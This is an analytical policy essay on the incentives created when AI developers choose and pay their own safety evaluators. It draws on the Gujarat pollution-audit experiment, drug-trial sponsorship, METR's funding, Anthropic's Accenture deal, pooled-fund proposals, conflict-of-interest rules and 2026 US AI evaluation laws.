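The Indian state of Gujarat requires heavily polluting factories to submit yearly audits by outside firms, which the factories traditionally chose and paid. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) tested an alternative with the state's pollution regulator in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They randomly put 233 of 473 factories under new rules for two years and left the rest under the old ones.

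The new rules made four changes:

- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements, a procedure known as back-checking.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were closer to the back-checks.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, such as soot and dust. Back-checks put the true figure at 59%. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules and reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement didn't come only from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

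Emissions from factories under the new rules also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, about enough to move a factory from the median to the 42nd percentile. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which the regulator was most likely to punish. The regulator adopted random assignment in 2015.

The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because every factory under the new rules got the first three together. Fear of back-checks might have kept auditors honest even if the factories had gone on paying them. The bonus for accuracy came a year later, but by then the auditors also had a year's experience of the new system. Testing the first three changes in every combination would have split the factories into eight groups of about 59, too few to detect modest differences reliably.

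Regulators could copy random assignment and central payment for AI fairly easily, but back-checks would be harder. An engineer can measure soot again, but evaluators have no agreed way to measure, say, a model's willingness to deceive. A second team could rerun an automated test and catch invented or careless results, though this wouldn't show whether the test measured the right thing. AI also has few evaluators. If only three could do a particular job, random assignment would give a developer the same evaluator as the year before a third of the time. Honest AI reports may also change little unless, as in Gujarat, someone can punish the violations they reveal.

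### What sponsorship does to medical research

Drug companies pay for many of the trials of their own products. *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (Lundh and colleagues, 2017), a review for Cochrane, an international network that assesses medical evidence, compared sponsored studies with independent ones. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37), so if half of the independent studies reported this, about 64% of the sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable conclusion (1.19 to 1.51).

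Sponsored studies did no worse on standard quality checks, such as how researchers divided patients into groups, and they did better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who received which treatment. Any bias therefore probably enters through choices that these checks miss. For example, a company can compare its drug with too low a dose of a rival's, or leave a disappointing trial unpublished. Lundh and colleagues also found that the conclusions of sponsored studies matched their results less well.

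These comparisons are observational, so some of the difference may not be due to bias. Companies may mostly pay for large trials of drugs that already look promising. But the review is a useful warning for AI, where a well-run test can still favour its sponsor through the choice of tasks, harness or rival models. OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath raised this concern even though Epoch's mathematicians did careful work. The figure of 1.27 doesn't apply to AI, since nobody has compared enough paid and unpaid AI evaluations to calculate an equivalent. Developers could help produce one by having a paid evaluator and an unpaid one test the same model without seeing each other's work.

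### How AI evaluators get their money

METR doesn't accept payment from the companies it assesses. For example, it assessed Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. METR's income comes mainly from donations, and a small part comes from a contract to help the European AI Office assess the risk of losing control of AI. It also refuses donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. METR's *Why donate?* presents independent funding as one way it keeps its research accurate.

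METR still benefits from AI companies, which give it a significant amount of free model use. Its founder, Beth Barnes, acknowledges in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that it is not immune from conflicting incentives. Her undated post describes a looser donation policy, under which METR would consider gifts from AI company employees other than senior decision-makers, as long as those gifts made up less than half its funding. The stricter rule on METR's own pages removes the conflict created by such gifts but also excludes many of the people who care most about the subject and can afford to give.

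Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, call charitable funding unpredictable and too small to support the whole field. Barnes writes that fundraising limits METR's recruiting because AI companies pay so much. A donor may also have ties to the company being assessed. The newsletter article *Who Funds the Watchdogs* gives the example of Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, is married to its president and helped found Coefficient Giving, a dominant funder of AI safety work. The article found no evidence that his job had influenced the foundation's grants, but argued that nothing would prevent this. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, have questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. These ties are a reason for disclosure and for having several funders, but they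 are weaker evidence of bias than a direct fee would be, since a donor doesn't usually lose money when an evaluator reports a fault.

Commercial assessors can have a financial interest in a client beyond their fee. Zvi Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its four assessors, for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence. But the owners of any assessor that hopes to be bought by its client have a strong reason to keep that client happy, and the usual rules on fees would not cover this incentive.

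### Anthropic's appointment of Accenture

In September 2026, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, which includes attacking models to expose their flaws, checking whether they behave as intended and testing their safeguards. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic said that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. The announcement gives no separate price for the evaluations.

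Anthropic and Accenture already did a lot of business together. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, adds that Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers signed the open letter calling for independent embedded evaluators. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, the letter said that frontier AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator, that an evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with them, and that its pay should not depend on its findings. Accenture appears to fail the second condition, but nothing in the announcement suggests that it fails the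 other two.

Anthropic said that funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources, but that there was no settled system for this and the work was too important to wait. It also argued that Accenture knows how businesses use AI in practice, which a small research group might not. The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* adds that the agreement lets Anthropic appoint other evaluators. Anthropic was already discussing work that nonprofits such as METR would pay for themselves. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees access close to that of its own risk assessment staff.

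Accenture's annual revenue is about $70 billion, so even $200 million a year from Anthropic would be around 0.3% of it, and the firm could easily afford to lose the evaluation work. Faculty, which is much smaller, might find that harder. The larger risk is to Accenture's other business, because if it reported that Claude was unsafe for companies to use, it would be criticising a product that its own consultants recommend to clients. But it also has a reason to find faults early, since those clients would blame it if Claude failed. Outsiders cannot tell which incentive is stronger, and the open letter's second condition would remove the need to guess.

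Anthropic later published its own requirements for evaluators. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that they bar evaluators from owning shares in the company or depending on it financially or operationally. Anthropic decides what counts as dependence, and therefore whether Accenture qualifies. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* notes experts' concern that Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them.

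Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits the parallel is imperfect. One important difference is that a bank can't choose its examiner or offer the examiner's employer other work. Anthropic could have come closer to that independence without a new law by giving the evaluation funding to a university or foundation and letting it choose the evaluator.

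### Four ways to take the choice away

| Arrangement | Who selects the evaluator | Who pays | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory levy | Depends on the law | All the companies it covers | Doesn't by itself stop a company from choosing its evaluator |
| Pooled fund | An administrator | Companies, through the fund | The administrator may have too few qualified evaluators to choose from |
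| Regulator-ordered review | The regulator or the company | The company under review | The regulator has to decide that a review is needed |
| Public institute | The government | Usually taxpayers | Political pressure, limited budgets and often voluntary access |

Kalkar and colleagues combine the first two by proposing a compulsory levy on AI companies and a separate administrator who assigns and pays the evaluators. Two members of the group work for Humane Intelligence, which evaluates AI systems and could gain from a larger market, but their proposal would prevent evaluators from governing the fund.

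One of their models is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created after the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. In a single year, Enron had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other work. The PCAOB now inspects the auditors of public companies, and a compulsory fee on companies and brokers funds it. But public companies still hire and pay their own auditors, through a committee of their board of directors. The PCAOB is a good precedent for a levy and for what *Frontier AI Auditing* calls an "auditor of auditors", but not for assigning evaluators. In 2023, its inspectors found serious deficiencies in about 46% of the audits they reviewed. They deliberately pick risky audits, so the overall rate is probably lower, but inspection hasn't eliminated serious deficiencies.

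Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that help fund the US Food and Drug Administration's reviews of their products, but they still run and pay for the trials themselves. The fees came with deadlines for the agency's decisions. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. Companies that can't choose their evaluator may still gain influence by negotiating how fast it works.

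Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can require a financial firm to pay for a report by an independent "skilled person", appointed by either the regulator or the firm. Regulator-ordered reviews like this would suit an AI company after a serious incident, but they are less useful for catching problems nobody suspects yet. If the firm makes the appointment and the regulator does not check its choice carefully, the arrangement becomes issuer-pays again.

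Companies can set up a pool voluntarily. Meta, for example, put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to run its Oversight Board, which hears appeals about posts on its platforms, for an initial six years. The board still depends on Meta for further funding. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that AI companies contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI to a common fund, which they estimated at $10 million to $50 million for each leading company in 2025. Even the higher figure is only a quarter of the $200 million a year that Anthropic expects to invest alongside Accenture, although that money is for building capacity as well as testing models. Companies could leave a voluntary fund when they expected a bad result, so the fund needs either long-term commitments or a law requiring contributions.

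A public institute doesn't need to collect fees from companies, and its staff have no clients to lose. But it may still depend on companies for access, as CAISI does, and a government can cut its budget or discourage findings that embarrass a national champion. A fund could hire the institute's staff for some assessments, or the institute could check a sample of private evaluators' assessments.

### From a fee to a report

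Suppose a law adopted Koivula and Tlaie's rate and gave the money to the kind of fund that Kalkar and colleagues describe. An assessment might then proceed as follows:

1. A developer that spends $40 billion a year on AI infrastructure pays a levy of $20 million in advance. The amount doesn't depend on its results.
2. The administrator divides the fund's money into five accounts: assessments, a reserve for retests and incidents, grants for better methods and new evaluators, public reporting, and administration.
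3. When the developer has a new model, an independent committee announces what the assessment must cover. Three licensed evaluators submit plans that name the model version, methods, access needed and price.
4. The committee rejects one plan as technically inadequate and compares prices for the other two, at $1.5 million and $1.8 million. It can choose the more expensive one if that evaluator has done better work. The developer may object to a documented conflict of interest or a lack of expertise, but it can't choose between them.
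5. The evaluator asks for training records, and the developer offers a summary instead. A neutral arbitration authority decides whether the summary is enough.
6. The administrator pays in stages, when the evaluator has collected its data, delivered its evidence and submitted its final assessment. It checks that certified staff followed the approved plan. It doesn't need to see the findings, and it pays no bonus for a pass or for finding more faults.
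7. The developer and the body that licenses evaluators receive the full report. If the developer fixes a fault, the evaluator tests the model again. The public gets a statement of what the evaluator tested, the overall result and its limits.

In the earlier formula, the fund reduces r to nearly zero because the developer no longer decides who gets the next assessment, but it does not change s. An evaluator with $50 million of consulting work for the developer would still risk $2.5 million by reporting a serious fault. A pooled fund would therefore not make Accenture independent of Anthropic unless the fund's rules also barred evaluators that have other business with the developer.

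Speed is another problem with competitive bidding. Leading laboratories release a new model about every two months, according to Kalkar and colleagues. If bidding took three weeks and testing took the 20 business days that evaluators often need, the process would last seven weeks even without a dispute over access. The committee could save time by assigning each developer an evaluator in advance for a year and holding separate competitions only for unusual tests.

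### Conflict-of-interest rules

Kalkar and colleagues endorse barring people from evaluating a company if they or an immediate family member directly own its shares. This matters in AI because many skilled evaluators used to work for developers. Koivula and Tlaie point out that former employees often can't sell their shares for some time, so a rule that only told them to sell would not work. Those evaluators would have to wait until they could sell or assess a different company. The rule should also cover options and promised shares, but it could reasonably allow evaluators to own broad investment funds, which hold small stakes in almost every large company.

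The prospect of a job at a company can be worth as much to an evaluator as shares in it. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016), in *Revolving Doors on Wall Street*, studied credit analysts who left to work for companies they had rated. Before moving, these analysts rated their future employers higher than other agencies did, but did not do the same for other companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends cooling-off periods for moves in both directions. US law requires an audit firm to wait a year before auditing a client that has hired a member of its audit team as chief executive or for a top finance job. An AI rule would need to cover researchers as well as executives, since developers mostly hire evaluators for technical work. A long ban could discourage talented people from becoming evaluators, so a fund might pay them for part of the waiting period.

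US law also bars auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. Kalkar and colleagues would similarly ban AI evaluators from selling advice or repairs to the companies they assess. An evaluator that designs a safeguard and later tests it is checking its own work. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role at OpenAI looks a lot like contract work, so such a ban might stop Goodfire from also assessing OpenAI. Under the ban, evaluators could still explain what a developer needs to fix, as long as they didn't charge for fixing it.

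Rotation limits how long an evaluator can depend on one client. Koivula and Tlaie would make assessors leave a company after a set period. US audit law lets the firm stay but requires the lead partner and the partner who reviews the audit to change every five years, which preserves more of the firm's knowledge of the client. For AI, the administrator could replace the lead evaluator every two or three years and the whole organisation less often, with a short overlap so the old team can pass on what it knows. Rotation works badly where the developer chooses the replacement, because each change gives it another chance to look for a lenient evaluator.

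Someone also has to enforce these rules. Koivula and Tlaie call for a protected channel through which assessors can report interference, and for penalties for companies that retaliate. Public disclosure would also help, but readers can't easily judge how much a conflict of interest affected a report, so assessors with serious conflicts should recuse themselves.

### What the 2026 laws leave to developers

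Most of the new US laws deal with who may call themselves an independent evaluator but do much less about who chooses and pays one. The table combines Kalkar and colleagues' comparison of laws, which runs to October 2026, with later federal proposals described in Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). "Not listed" means that neither source names anyone.

| Law or proposal | Is an evaluation compulsory? | Who selects the evaluator | Who pays | Whose criteria apply |
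|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813, enacted September 2026 | No | A state agency approves evaluators; the choice among them is not listed | Not listed | Evaluators must have documented methods of their own |
| Illinois SB 315, enacted July 2026 | Yes, every year from 2028 for large frontier developers | The developer hires a competent, "financially independent" auditor | Not listed, though the developer does the hiring | The law's own requirements on catastrophic risk |
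| Connecticut HB 5222, enacted May 2026 | No | The state approves up to five evaluators; the choice among them is not listed | Not listed | Risk standards set by the state |
| Great American AI Act, discussion draft, June 2026 | Audits twice a year for frontier models | CAISI licenses evaluators; the choice among them is not listed | Not listed | Catastrophic risk; author of detailed criteria not listed |
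| FRONTIER Act, introduced July 2026 and later revised | Twice a year for the largest developers in the July version | The Commerce Department licenses evaluators; the choice among them is not listed | Not listed | CAISI would develop standards, but the revised bill makes no federal safety standards binding |
| MONITOR Act, proposed by December 2026 | Government approval before release of an advanced model | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
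| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft, by December 2026 | Evaluators work inside AI companies | The government | Not listed | Not listed |

Congress had passed none of the federal proposals by December 4. California also enacted AB 1405, which requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029.

Illinois has the strongest of the three state laws because it requires an audit, but its law also comes closest to the issuer-pays model. If a developer pays its auditor, the definition of "financially independent" has to allow for that payment. It might mean that the auditor owns no shares in the developer, does no other business with it, or gets only a small part of its income from the developer. Before 2008, the major rating agencies could have owned no shares in the banks and still competed for their fees.

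State approval in California and Connecticut should keep out unqualified evaluators, but a company that volunteers for an assessment can presumably still shop for the approved evaluator it likes best. Government approval didn't prevent shopping among the agencies that rated mortgage securities. Connecticut limits the problem by setting the standards itself, so an evaluator can't win clients by offering easier criteria. But a company that passes may be able to use the result as evidence when defending a civil lawsuit, which makes a lenient evaluator more valuable.

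The Great American AI Act would also protect licensed evaluators from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct. This might persuade cautious firms to enter the field, but it would remove one of the few penalties for a careless report. The SAFE AI Act goes furthest in taking the choice of evaluator away from developers, because the government would place its own evaluators inside the companies. Most of its provisions would not take effect for 18 months.

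Illinois has until 2028 to improve its system. The simplest change would be for the state to assign each developer an auditor from an approved list and collect the fee itself. It could then have a second auditor repeat part of the work in a random sample of cases. Illinois would then have all three changes that Gujarat's factories received at the start of the experiment.
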